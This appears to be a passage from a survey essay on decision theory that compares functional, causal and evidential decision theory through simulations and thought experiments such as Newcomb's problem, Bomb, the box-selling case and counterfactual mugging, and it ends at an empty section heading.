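*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) describes a computer simulation in which FDT and CDT agents compete. In each generation, the agents play a game many times and the program records their earnings. It then copies 1% of the agents, favouring those that earned the most, and removes 1%, mostly those that earned the least. It also picks 0.1% of the agents and gives each a random type. A type of agent that earns more than its rivals should therefore spread.

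The first game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. The population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of Cooperators, Defectors and FDT agents. The Defectors stand for CDT agents, which always defect in a single round. Before playing, each agent receives a signal about its opponent's type, which is right 90% of the time. An FDT agent cooperates if the signal indicates another FDT agent, and otherwise defects. In the first generation the expected earnings per round are:

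| | Against a CDT agent | Against a Cooperator | Against an FDT agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT agent | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.70 | 6.8 |
| CDT agent | 4.00 | 10.00 | 4.30 | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 1.00 | 7.00 | 1.30 | 3.1 |

An FDT agent does slightly worse than a CDT agent against the other two types, because it sometimes mistakes them for its own kind and cooperates. It gains its lead entirely from meeting other FDT agents. FDT came to dominate this population, and it did well in six further runs with randomly chosen payoffs. When the signal was accurate 60% of the time or less, cooperation was never worthwhile for FDT agents, so they defected and spread no faster than CDT agents. When it was accurate about 65% of the time, FDT agents eventually won.

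FDT also took over when CDT agents started with a large majority, though it needed more generations. Topper concludes that FDT can invade a population of CDT agents, but not vice versa. But random mutation helps whichever type is rare. While CDT agents are the majority, mutation turns more of them into FDT agents than the reverse. With mutation switched off, the ratio of CDT to FDT agents stayed at about nine to one. With mutation on, FDT agents began cooperating with one another only when the two groups were about equal in size, so that run doesn't show that a few FDT agents could have spread without mutation.

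In the second game, each agent faces Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, prizes of 10,000 and 1,000, and a predictor who is right 99% of the time. An FDT agent expects 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910 per round, and a CDT agent expects 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100. FDT spread so fast that even a population that started with only CDT agents reached the same result after 200 generations. When Topper drew the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT quickly took over in three of six runs, and in those three the predictor was right at least 69% of the time.

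In the third game, each agent picks a number between 0 and 100, trying to match two-thirds of the average guess. Some agents guess at random. FDT agents assume that all FDT agents will make the same guess. CDT agents forecast the guesses of the random guessers and the FDT agents but ignore other CDT agents. With equal numbers of each type, CDT agents guess 23.68 and FDT agents guess 21.05, which is the correct answer. The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT.

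This last result is weak evidence against CDT. Topper admits that the CDT agents' model of one another is rather shallow. A CDT agent can forecast other people's guesses even though it treats them as beyond its influence. If CDT agents correctly included other CDT agents in the forecast, CDT and FDT agents would all guess 20, which would be exactly two-thirds of the average, and FDT would have no advantage.

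The prisoner's dilemma favours FDT in another way, because the signal reveals an agent's type rather than what it is about to do. An FDT agent cooperates with an opponent that appears to follow FDT, but defects against a Cooperator that would certainly have cooperated. Treating agents according to type fits badly with Yudkowsky and Soares's condition that a fair problem should respond only to behaviour. Topper also leaves out EDT, citing its problems and unpopularity, although EDT agents that could recognise one another would cooperate too. Agents also cannot rewrite their own rules, which excludes Son-of-CDT. One simplification works against FDT. Its agents respond only to the signal, so even when everyone follows FDT, they defect whenever the signal is wrong.

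Topper hoped to settle the argument over the transparent boxes with a simulation. It selects for total earnings over many rounds, which include the benefit of favourable forecasts, so it tests which rule is best to have in advance. The same game also supports the causal theorist's claim that CDT agents never get less than FDT agents looking at the same boxes. When the second box is full, an FDT agent takes 10,000 and a CDT agent takes 11,000. When it is empty, both take 1,000. FDT agents multiply because they see a full second box in about 99 of every 100 rounds, while CDT agents see one in about 1.

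### How much a theory affects the forecast

Topper's model assumes that the predictor responds to how an agent chooses. Sjölander (2026) works out how strong this influence must be for people to benefit from following a one-boxing theory, in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. The paper scores a theory by the average utility people would get if a policy-maker caused everyone to follow it, for example through education.

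In Sjölander's model, the predictor can use background facts such as age, sex and education, which may influence the theory a person follows. The predictor may also use signs that the theory itself produces, perhaps in eye movements, body language or brain activity. The theory has a causal effect on the prediction only through these signs.

Let x be the small prize and z the large one. Let a be the chance that she forecasts two-boxing when everyone follows CDT, and b the chance that she does so when everyone follows a theory that recommends one box. The average earnings are:

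- CDT: x + z × (1 − a)
- One-boxing theory: z × (1 − b)

CDT earns more when x is greater than z × (a − b). Writing Δ for a − b, the causal effect of the theory on the forecast, the condition is

Δ < x/z

Sjölander compares CDT with EDT and doesn't discuss FDT. But the result applies to any theory that leads everyone to take one box, as long as theories that recommend the same act also produce the same forecasts.

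Suppose the prizes are $1,000 and $2,000, so the threshold x/z is 0.5. If the predictor forecasts two-boxing for 80% of people when they follow CDT and for 20% when they follow the one-boxing theory, Δ is 0.6. The one-boxing theory then earns $1,600 on average and CDT earns $1,400. If the figures are 70% and 30%, Δ is 0.4, and CDT earns $1,600 while the one-boxing theory earns $1,400. With the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.001.

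A predictor can be accurate even when Δ is zero. MacAskill's predictor knows only people's nationality, and she would be right 99% of the time if 99% of Scots took one box and 99% of the English took both. If someone persuaded the English two-boxers to take one box, her forecasts would stay the same, so each of them would get $1,000 less.

By Sjölander's measure, CDT also does better than FDT for the agent that reads about FDT on Wednesday, after the predictor has made her forecast, however accurate she is. A defender of FDT will object that the measure counts only causal effects. This objection is fair if the predictor foresaw how the agent would reason on Thursday, but not if she based her forecast on the agent's nationality, because FDT then also recommends taking both boxes.

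Sjölander adds that a theory that makes people choose at random might beat both of the others. Suppose the prizes are again $1,000 and $2,000, people take both boxes with probability p, and the predictor forecasts two-boxing with probability p². Always taking one box earns $2,000 and always taking both earns $1,000. Taking both a quarter of the time earns, on average, 0.25 × $1,000 + (1 − 0.0625) × $2,000 = $2,125. Choosing at random earns more here because the predictor is much worse at detecting an occasional two-boxer than a constant one.

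### Newcomb's Revenge

Which theory is best to have in advance also depends on which problems an agent will face. In Newcomb's Revenge, the demon pays the million only to people who would take both boxes in the ordinary problem. Suppose she identifies them by simulating everyone in that problem. An FDT agent then leaves with $1,000 and a CDT agent with $1,001,000.

The post *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, argues that FDT loses here only because the demon deceives the simulated agent. It proposes comparing theories on problems where predictors simulate agents perfectly and see only what the agents do, not which theory they follow. The agents must also know everything about their situation in advance, including what kinds of simulation they might be in.

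The second condition excludes Newcomb's Revenge as usually described, because the simulated agent believes it faces the ordinary problem. If the agent knew that the simulation served the demon's purposes, an FDT agent would choose both boxes in the simulation as well and collect $1,001,000. The rule about what predictors can see excludes a cruder demon who pays people for following CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares's fairness condition excludes both cases.

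The post gives a reason for these exclusions, which may otherwise look convenient for FDT. If we allow Newcomb's Revenge, we should also allow "Newcomb's Apology", in which the predictor pays the million to anyone whose simulated self takes one box in the ordinary problem. The FDT agent then leaves with $1,001,000 and the CDT agent with $1,000. Every problem in which deceiving the simulated agent hurts FDT has a mirror image in which the deception helps FDT. If we give the two equal weight, they cancel out, and only the problems without deception affect the ranking.

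The argument depends on the equal weights. Suppose an agent will meet exactly one of the three problems, with perfect predictors. FDT earns $999,000 more than CDT in Newcomb's problem, $1,000,000 less in the Revenge and $1,000,000 more in the Apology. FDT therefore has higher expected earnings unless the Revenge is at least about as likely as the other two together. It seems safe to assume that the Revenge is less likely than that, but this is a judgement about which problems agents will meet and not a feature of FDT.

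A further objection in the comments on the post is that if the simulated agent learns that the real one is facing the Revenge, it can tell that it is a simulation, so its answer no longer shows how a real person would respond to Newcomb's problem. The post's author replies that real and simulated agents must have the same information, so neither can tell which it is, and both should decide based on how common each kind of problem is. An FDT agent therefore has no fixed answer to Newcomb's problem. In the author's example, a small version of Newcomb's problem has stakes of $1 and $1,000, and a version of the Revenge that depends on the answer to the small problem has stakes of $1 million and $1 billion. An FDT agent that might be in either would take both boxes in the small problem, giving up $1,000 for the chance of $1 billion.

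One commenter objects that an AI system can't safely assume it knows which problems and simulations exist. Another says that Newcomb's problem is unfair on a reasonable definition, because the predictor punishes people for choosing the act with the best causal effects. The restrictions are sensible for comparing theories when agents understand their situation. But they also narrow the claim that FDT does best in advance, since a real agent's mistakes about its situation might not cancel out.

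### Buying a box at an expected loss

Causal theorists can explain why CDT agents earn less in Newcomb's problem, since the predictor gave them less to choose from. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case where a CDT agent hands over money it could have kept.

A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, at $1 each. The buyer may buy at most one. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to buy. Buyer and seller agree that her prediction is right with probability 75%, and the buyer has no coin or other source of randomness that she can't predict.

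Whichever box the buyer takes, there is a 25% chance that it holds $3. The purchase is therefore worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 on average. EDT recommends buying nothing, and so does FDT on Oesterheld and Conitzer's reading of it. A CDT agent reasons differently:

1. Its choice can't affect yesterday's prediction. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities it gives to the seller's having predicted that it would buy B1 or B2, and p₀ the probability that she predicted it would buy neither. These add up to 1.
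2. B1 holds $3 unless she predicted B1, so the chance that it is full is p₀ + p₂. The chance that B2 is full is p₀ + p₁.
3. Together these chances come to 2p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1 + p₀, which is at least 1. So at least one of the boxes has a 50% chance or better of being full.
4. Buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, and buying nothing is worth $0. The agent buys.

After paying for its box, the CDT agent treats its own choice as evidence like any other. It concludes that the box is probably empty and has an expected value of only 75 cents. The agent could have foreseen before buying that it would regret the purchase.

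The causal theorist's usual defence doesn't work here. Schwarz tested the theories by comparing people who face the same situation, and CDT did well on that test in Newcomb's problem. It does badly on the same test when the seller has predicted that the buyers will choose B1, and so has left B1 empty and put $3 in B2. If the buyers are all CDT agents, about three-quarters of them buy B1 and lose $1, while the rest buy B2 and gain $2, for an average loss of 25 cents. People who are offered the same boxes and decline to buy lose nothing.

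The seller doesn't need to be very accurate. If she is right 60% of the time, she can put $2.25 in each box she expects the buyer to leave. A CDT agent values one of the boxes at $1.125 or more and pays $1 for it, though the box it buys contains an average of only 90 cents (40% of $2.25). Oesterheld and Conitzer show that any accuracy above 50% is enough. People are often that predictable even when it puts them at a disadvantage. An online program that plays rock-paper-scissors has reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

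A causal theorist might answer that a true CDT agent would make itself unpredictable. Tossing a coin to choose a box would give it an expected gain of 50 cents. But CDT is at best indifferent between tossing the coin and taking the box that looks better. The seller can also watch for coin-tossing and empty both boxes if she sees it. Tossing the coin then *causes* a loss, so a CDT agent goes back to picking a box. And if the agent is a deterministic computer program, a seller who has its code can predict it perfectly.

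Some causal theorists also require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it must still look best by CDT's calculation when you assume you will make it. No option here meets that requirement. If you expect to buy one box, the other looks better. If you expect to buy nothing, both boxes are probably full, so buying looks better.

A more promising change is to let the agent keep several sets of probabilities, including one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is. It judges each option by the set that gives that option the lowest value. Each purchase then has a negative value, so the agent buys neither box. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is worth $1,000 more on every set. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT". The case does count against the standard formula, but not against the dominance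 argument for two-boxing, since neither buying nor declining is better in every state of the boxes.

### A certain loss over two choices

The two sides disagree about which probabilities to use when calculating the expected loss, so Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the case to make the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. The buyer can't commit on Monday to any choice on Tuesday.

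A CDT agent knows on Monday that it will buy a box on Tuesday. It evaluates that purchase as it would someone else's, and expects to lose 25 cents. It therefore pays 20 cents to avoid the purchase. This guarantees a loss, although the agent could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

If there is a mistake, it is Tuesday's purchase. An EDT agent that knew it would reason by CDT on Tuesday would also pay on Monday. The conflict between Monday and Tuesday also differs from a causal agent's change of mind in Newcomb's problem, where the agent can influence the boxes only before the predictor scans it. In this case, the prediction comes before both choices, and nothing relevant happens between them.

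Self-modification would only partly help a causal agent. If the agent could commit to a whole plan on Monday, it would see that refusing both offers is better than paying 20 cents, so it would avoid the certain loss. But it could no longer affect Sunday's prediction, so it would still prefer a plan to buy one of the boxes to a plan to buy nothing. It would need to change its rule before Sunday to avoid the expected loss as well.

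We could instead ask the agent to follow the plan it would have bound itself to before its first decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that this can make trivial choices important. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. Her first decision comes before the scan, so the best plan is to take one box. If she had no decision to make about the peppermint, her first decision would come after the scan, and the best plan would be to take both boxes.

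### Ahmed's bets

The philosopher Arif Ahmed uses two successive choices to attack the argument for two-boxing directly. His puzzle comes from the book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), and Schwarz works through it in the blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. The clear box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before learning what the opaque box holds, the agent must bet on whether her forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75. A bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The totals are:

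| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet that she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet that she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet that she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

The agent is almost certain that she has foreseen its choice, so at the second stage it bets that she was right and ends up in the first or third row. But the fourth row is better than the first whatever she expected, and the second is better than the third. Either way, a CDT agent makes one pair of choices knowing that another pair would have left it better off.

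The case for two-boxing relies on the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that a particular alternative would make you better off. Ahmed argues that any reason to accept this principle is equally a reason to apply it to sequences of acts. Since CDT violates the principle for sequences, he concludes that its defenders have no good reason to rely on it for single acts.

Schwarz replies that an agent controls only the choice it is making now and should treat its later choices like someone else's. Two people who defect in a prisoner's dilemma would have been better off if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. Likewise, an agent choosing between boxes can't also make itself place the other bet later.

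This is odd, because the agent's aims don't change between the stages and it learns nothing unexpected. Schwarz explains this in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* with a version of the problem in which the agent may also toss a coin to choose between one box and two. The predictor can foresee that the agent will toss the coin but not how the coin will land. He assumes a form of CDT in which you consider only the choices that look best when you suppose you will make them, and then pick the most valuable of these.

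If the agent chooses one stage at a time, it can settle on taking one box and then betting that the predictor was right. The predictor foresees this and puts $100 in the box, so the agent gets $125. If the agent makes both choices at once, it can't settle on that plan, because if it expected to follow it, it would see that taking both boxes and betting against the predictor would pay $175. The only plan it can settle on is to toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong. The box then has only a 50% chance of holding $100. The plan pays $125 if it does and $25 if it doesn't, for an average of $75.

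So an agent who controls both choices gets worse options and earns $50 less. For any given contents of the box, the coin plan does at least as well as the separate choices, but an agent who can choose a plan is less likely to find the box full. This is a good answer to Ahmed. Causal theorists usually explain why one-boxers are rich in the same way, by saying that they were given better options, except that here the agent who gets the better options is a causal one.

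A CDT agent loses money in a case that Gallow describes in a comment on Schwarz's post. The agent picks box A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next box, with A following C. A perfect predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next one, and a bill for $100 in the one after that. Suppose the agent has picked A. If the predictor expected it to keep A, then A is empty and B holds $100. If she expected it to switch, A holds the bill and B is empty. Either way, B is worth $100 more than A and switching costs $60, so a CDT agent always switches. It ends up with an empty box and has lost $60, whereas keeping its first box would have cost nothing. Schwarz agrees that the agent must switch if the predictor can foresee everything it does, and he finds the case worrying.

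### Losses to an agent that looks only forward

Gallow's agent loses money, but an agent that cares only about its own future has no reason to keep box A. By the second stage the bill is already in the box, so paying $60 to get rid of it saves $40. The agent would be better off if it were the kind that keeps its box, just as a CDT agent in Topper's simulation would be better off if it were the kind that leaves the 1,000 behind, but neither can get that benefit by acting differently now.

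The buyer in Oesterheld and Conitzer's case, by contrast, still has the dollar it cares about and can keep it by declining, whatever the seller has done. Suppose the agent that learns of FDT after a forecast meets this seller, and her 75% accuracy holds for agents like it. Agents that follow FDT buy nothing and end up with 25 cents more on average than those that follow CDT, even when the boxes are filled in the same way.

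This is a problem for the fourth premise of the argument for causal reasoning, that following FDT in response to past forecasts can only reduce the agent's utility. The critic can keep the premise by measuring the loss with the probabilities that CDT uses before the purchase. But the agent knows beforehand that it will abandon those probabilities as soon as it has chosen. An agent that wants as much money as possible from now on has a reason of its own to treat its choice as evidence about the boxes, or at least to be more cautious than standard CDT.

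That reason isn't enough to justify FDT, because an EDT agent also declines to buy, and so does the cautious causal agent with several sets of probabilities, which still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The seller's profit also depends on the buyer not seeing inside her boxes. A buyer that could see $3 in one box would buy it and gain $2, and if the seller had predicted that it would buy the other box, she would be wrong.

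## Whether to set aside what one already knows

Knowing what is in a box normally helps an agent choose. For example, it would help a buyer to see which box held the seller's $3. FDT nevertheless requires agents to leave some of their knowledge out of the calculation. The hitchhiker who has reached the city knows that it is safe, but pays as though it were still planning its answer in the desert. Defenders say the agent is following the policy that was best in advance, but this claim is incomplete unless they specify what the policy was in advance of.

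### In advance of what

Suppose that Newcomb's predictor bases her forecast on the agent's DNA, read at birth, and is still right 99% of the time. Cooper and colleagues point out that CDT then recommends two-boxing at every point after the agent's birth. A woman of twenty who follows CDT and can bind herself irrevocably, decades before she sees the boxes, will reason that binding herself can't change what the predictor read. A plan to take both boxes is therefore worth $1,000 more to her than a plan to take one. Only someone who acted before the birth, such as an engineer designing the agent, could have caused a better forecast.

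Ex ante optimality has two versions, which give different answers here. In the causal version, a policy's value depends on what adopting it at the chosen time would cause. In the evidential version, it depends on what the agent should expect given that it has the policy. Cooper and colleagues use the evidential version. By that standard, the woman's policy of one-boxing is worth $990,000 and her policy of two-boxing $11,000, whatever her age, as long as she doesn't know the prediction.

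FDT's answer depends on how the predictor used the DNA. If she used it to work out how the agent would reason, her forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure, and an FDT agent takes one box. If she only noticed that people with a certain gene tend to take both boxes, the gene plays the same role as nationality in MacAskill's example of the Scots, and an FDT agent takes both.

The date matters to a causal planner because it determines what the planner can still influence, whereas an evidential planner cares about what it knows. If someone showed the woman the predictor's report on her twentieth birthday, the evidential calculation would then favour two-boxing, even though the boxes were still decades away. MacAskill describes a parent's hopes in a similar way in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. If long-dead predictors had filled the boxes and he didn't know what was in them,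 he would hope that his daughter followed EDT or FDT. If he knew and she didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT. Only the father's knowledge differs between the two cases, and in arguments about policies, "earlier" often just means "less informed".

### When a plan and an update disagree

Usually it makes no difference whether an agent plans its responses beforehand or waits to see what happens. Let x be something the agent might observe and π(x) the act that policy π prescribes in response. In ordinary problems the value of a policy is

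V(π) = Σ P(x) × U(x, π(x))

Each term contains the response to only one observation, so the agent can find the best policy by choosing the best act for each observation separately, as it would if it waited for the observation before choosing. This is why Demski's updateless agent still orders the sandwich it has learned it likes.

A predictor can upset this in two ways. She can make the chance of an observation depend on how the agent would respond to it, as she does with transparent boxes. She can also make the payoff after one observation depend on what the agent would have done after a different one. The general formula allows for both:

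V(π) = Σ P(x given π) × U(x, π)

A response that loses money in one term can now add more than that to the others. An updateless agent picks the policy with the highest total and follows it, even when it knows which term describes its actual situation. An agent that updates considers only that term.

### Bomb

MacAskill designed a case called Bomb to show how much an agent can lose by ignoring an observation. You must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left holds a bomb, and if you take it you will certainly burn slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you. She put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and nothing there if it took Left. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she expected you to take Right, so the bomb is in Left. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life,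 and no one will ever predict your choices again.

Let D be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for you as this death. Judged before the prediction, the policies have these expected losses:

- Take Left, even on seeing a bomb there: 10⁻²⁴ × D
- Take Right: $100

Left is the better policy unless D is more than $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's current annual output. Once you can see the bomb, Left costs you D for certain and Right costs $100. CDT and EDT agents then take Right, but an FDT agent still takes Left.

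MacAskill thinks that this refutes FDT. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, on which an agent that knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the one with the highest payoff. He anticipates the objection that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything, and replies that a similar principle for near-certainty would work as well. The arithmetic supports this reply, because if D is $10 million, a CDT agent would take Left to save $100 only if it thought the chance of a live bomb was below 1 in 100,000.

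Schwarz has the same reaction to cases with this structure, such as his $1 blackmailer. He finds it strange that FDT credits refusing to pay with the benefits of situations in which no blackmailer appears, since the agent doesn't refuse anything in those situations. Similarly, in Bomb, nearly all the value of "take Left if there is a bomb in it" comes from cases where there is no bomb.

A commenter on MacAskill's critique asks what the simulated agent sees. If it sees an empty Left box, it takes Left, which is free, and the predictor leaves the bomb out. If you then see a bomb, she has made one of her very rare errors, and your response to bombs had no influence on her. The best policy in this version is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb, so an FDT agent survives. FDT recommends taking Left and burning only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb and reads the note.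 MacAskill's objection depends on this second version, in which the predictor tests how you respond to a bomb and usually leaves the bomb out if you would have taken Left.

Demski defends taking Left in that version. He holds that anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's "construction". He thinks we should judge agents by how they deal with that construction. If a trillion trillion agents with the policy of taking Left went through the construction of Bomb, about one would burn and the rest would keep their $100. Nearly all agents with the other policy would find a bomb and pay the $100. MacAskill begins his story after the construction has already produced its least likely result.

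This is a good way to compare agent designs, but the person in front of the bomb can know exactly how she got there and still want to live.

Bomb also requires extraordinary confidence in the predictor's rule. Suppose that before seeing anything you thought there was a small chance, h, that whoever filled the boxes puts a bomb in everyone's Left box and leaves everyone the same note. The policy of taking Left then loses about h × D. If D is $10 million, taking Left is worse than taking Right whenever h is above 1 in 100,000. An FDT agent with ordinary doubts about the note would therefore pay the $100. MacAskill can stipulate that the agent has no such doubts, but people's intuitions about Bomb may come partly from failing to set those doubts aside.

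### Refusing a ransom

The 2026 reply that proposed pragmatic FDT compares Bomb to a ransomware attack. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data or leave it alone. If she encrypts it, the company can pay $100 to recover it, or refuse and suffer a large loss. A refusal hurts her too, through wasted work, bad publicity and police attention, so she forecasts the company's answer and attacks only if she expects it to pay. Encrypting the data corresponds to planting the bomb, and paying corresponds to taking Right. The ransomware case adds only the harm that a refusal does to the extortionist, which gives the predictor a reason to spare those who would refuse.

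A company that never pays will almost never suffer an attack. Once in a trillion trillion cases, the extortionist misjudges the company and attacks, and the company loses its data. On this view, the loss is an unlucky result of a good policy, and players of games accept such losses all the time. Similarly, a country that threatens to retaliate against an invasion may prevent one, but if the invaders come anyway, it has to carry out a threat that no longer does it any good.

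The comparison makes the policy of taking Left easier to understand. But companies that refuse ransoms usually have causal reasons too, since other criminals may hear about the refusal and look for easier victims. MacAskill excluded such reasons by making you the last person alive. A comparable company would be dealing in secret with the last extortionist it will ever meet, and about to lose everything. It is much less obvious that this company should refuse.

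According to the same reply, setting $100 against a horrible death tempts people to play safe out of fear. To allow for this, suppose that taking the Left box would cost you $1,000 instead of killing you, and that the predictor errs 1% of the time. A policy of taking Left then costs $10 on average, while a policy of taking Right costs about $100. Once you know that Left will cost you $1,000, taking it loses $900 more than taking Right. That choice no longer looks insane, and some people may be willing to make it. Guaranteed Payoffs still forbids it, because the principle applies however small the loss is.

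### An agent that learns the rules too late to plan

Someone who faces a bomb or a ransom demand could have thought about such threats beforehand. In another case, however, the agent finds a transparent box that holds either $1 or $100, and may take the money or leave it. The agent looks inside before learning how a perfect predictor filled the box. If the predictor foresaw that the agent would take $1 on finding it, she put in $1 with 99% probability and $100 otherwise. If she foresaw that the agent would leave the $1, she put in $100 with 99% probability and $1 otherwise.

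| Policy | Finds $1 | Finds $100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take whatever is there | 99% of the time, gets $1 | 1% of the time, gets $100 | $1.99 |
| Leave $1, but take $100 | 1% of the time, gets nothing | 99% of the time, gets $100 | $99 |

Suppose the agent finds $1. The agent gains a dollar by taking it, but the policy of leaving it is worth $97.01 more on average than the policy of taking it.

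The table is written for someone who knows the rules but not the contents. This agent was never in that position, because it had never heard of the game before it looked, and afterwards it knew both the rules and the contents. A critic can fairly ask whose plan the agent would be following if it left the dollar.

A defender can reply that the agent didn't need to know the rules beforehand, because a policy can be conditional: "If I ever learn that these are the rules, and I see $1, I will leave it." Even an agent that knows nothing about its future can compare this policy with one of taking the $1. If g is the chance of ever meeting the game, leaving the $1 is worth g × $97.01 more. Leaving it is still the better policy when the game is very unlikely, because a small g reduces the policy's costs and benefits in the same proportion.

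The same policy does harm in other games, and these matter more. A lying predictor might give the same explanation but in fact put in $100, with 99% probability, for agents who would take the $1, and $1, with the same probability, for those who would leave it. In this game, taking whatever is there earns $99.01 on average, and leaving the $1 earns $1. If an agent might meet either predictor, leaving the $1 is the better policy in advance only if the honest predictor is at least about 1% more likely than the liar. It seems reasonable to expect more honest explanations than perfectly reversed ones, but an agent that had never thought about either predictor had no probabilities for them. To say which policy was best in advance, we have to supply probabilities that the agent never had.

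Open-minded updatelessness is one proposal for giving the agent a standpoint from which to judge policies. In a comment on *In defense of open minded UDT*, one of the proposal's originators explains that the agent may revise its prior, the probabilities it uses to judge policies, when it becomes aware of new possibilities or reflects on how to set priors in general. On hearing the rules, an open-minded agent could add the game to its prior and then judge its policies without using the fact that it has seen $1. It would leave the dollar. The proposal requires the agent to distinguish becoming aware of a possibility from getting evidence about which possibility is real. Here the agent learned about the rules and the dollar within moments of each other, and it must use the rules to build its prior while leaving out what it learned about the dollar.

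### Paying for a coin that landed tails

In Bomb and in the game with $1 or $100, an agent with the recommended policy rarely ends up in the situation where the policy hurts it. In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, the agent ends up in that situation half the time. An honest predictor who is never wrong tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid her had it landed tails. The coin has landed tails, and she explains all this and asks for the money.

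Before the toss, the two policies are worth:

- Pay if asked: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- Refuse: $0

After the toss, paying costs you $100 and brings you nothing, so CDT and EDT agents refuse. An updateless agent pays because it still includes the heads outcome when it calculates expected value.

A CDT agent that heard the offer before the toss would have bound itself to pay if it could. Both sides therefore agree about the best policy to have in advance, but they disagree about whether someone who hears of the offer only after losing should pay. With transparent boxes, a defender of FDT can at least say that people who leave the $1,000 usually find a million dollars beside it. But in this case, everyone the predictor asks for money has already lost the toss, and no one who pays her gets anything back.

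Some people would pay to benefit a version of themselves, in another branch of the universe or another possible world, for whom the coin landed heads. We can exclude this motive by replacing the coin with a fact of arithmetic. The predictor makes her offer before anyone has computed a certain distant digit of π. If the digit is odd, she will ask you for $100. If it is even, she will give you $10,000, provided that you would have paid had it been odd. The digit turns out to be odd.

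Until someone calculates the digit of π, you can reasonably treat whether it is odd or even as a fair coin flip, and the policy of paying is again worth $4,950. Afterwards you know that the digit is odd and that, unlike the result of a coin flip, it could not have been different. An agent that pays at that point gives up $100 for the sake of a case that is logically impossible.

### Agents that can do the sum

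Whether an agent should pay may depend on how good it is at arithmetic. According to *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, an agent too weak to calculate the digit should agree to pay, whereas a powerful agent to which the answer is as obvious as 1 = 1 should refuse. But a weak agent writing a program for a powerful successor would want that successor to pay, even though the answer will be obvious to it. The weak agent gives each answer a 50% chance, and so calculates that a successor that pays is worth $4,950 more than one that refuses.

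The post suggests that the successor should avoid doing certain calculations, or at least avoid acting on their results. It would judge its policies by a "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical claims, inherited from makers who lacked the power to check them. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* points out an uncomfortable consequence. If an agent bets on digits of π much as it bets on coins, and never wants to change its own policy, its logical prior apparently can't change either. It will keep paying even when the answer is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. The right choice would then depend on the history of the agent's design. An agent whose makers had slow computers would pay, while an equally powerful agent that knows the same digit would refuse if its makers had already looked it up.

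You can do better than always paying if the predictor works by simulation and you can calculate the digit. When the digit is even, she has to find out what you would have done had it been odd. Suppose she tells a simulated copy of you that the digit is odd and asks it for $100. The copy can calculate the digit too, so it will discover that she has told it something false. You can therefore check the digit and pay only if she is wrong. If the digit is even, the copy pays and you receive $10,000. If it is odd, she is right and you keep your $100. This policy is worth $5,000 on average, $50 more than always paying.

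This doesn't work with an ordinary coin, because the copy can't calculate how the coin landed. To restore the original problem, the predictor would have to simulate an agent that checks the digit and gets the wrong answer, which means falsifying part of its arithmetic while leaving the rest of its reasoning intact. No one has a principled method for doing that. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* thinks the arithmetic version is not well defined. This objection seems right for agents that can calculate the digit, unless someone specifies what the predictor imagines. The arithmetic coin works like an ordinary one if the agent can't calculate the digit.

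Repeating the request makes a fixed prior look worse. Suppose the predictor returns every day with the same offer about the same digit. An updateless agent with a fixed logical prior pays every day, because under that prior a policy of always paying is worth $4,950 a day. After ten years it has paid about $365,000 over a digit it has known to be odd since the first day. An agent that learned from its calculations would have stopped. Such learning is hard to fit into updateless theory, because the theory's main idea is that some of what an agent learns should not change what it does.

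Another comment on *In defense of open minded UDT* treats the prior as the result of a bargain between the possibilities, and suggests that the bargain's terms might then depend on how much is at stake. Perhaps an agent in the "odd" possibility would agree to lose $100 once, but not every day forever. *Two Types of Updatelessness* considers giving up full updatelessness for gambles that help the agent in some possibilities but hurt it in others. It also considers giving up the demand that an agent always endorse its own policy. One of Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments for preferring FDT to CDT rests on that demand, so giving it up would weaken their case.

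### How far back to go

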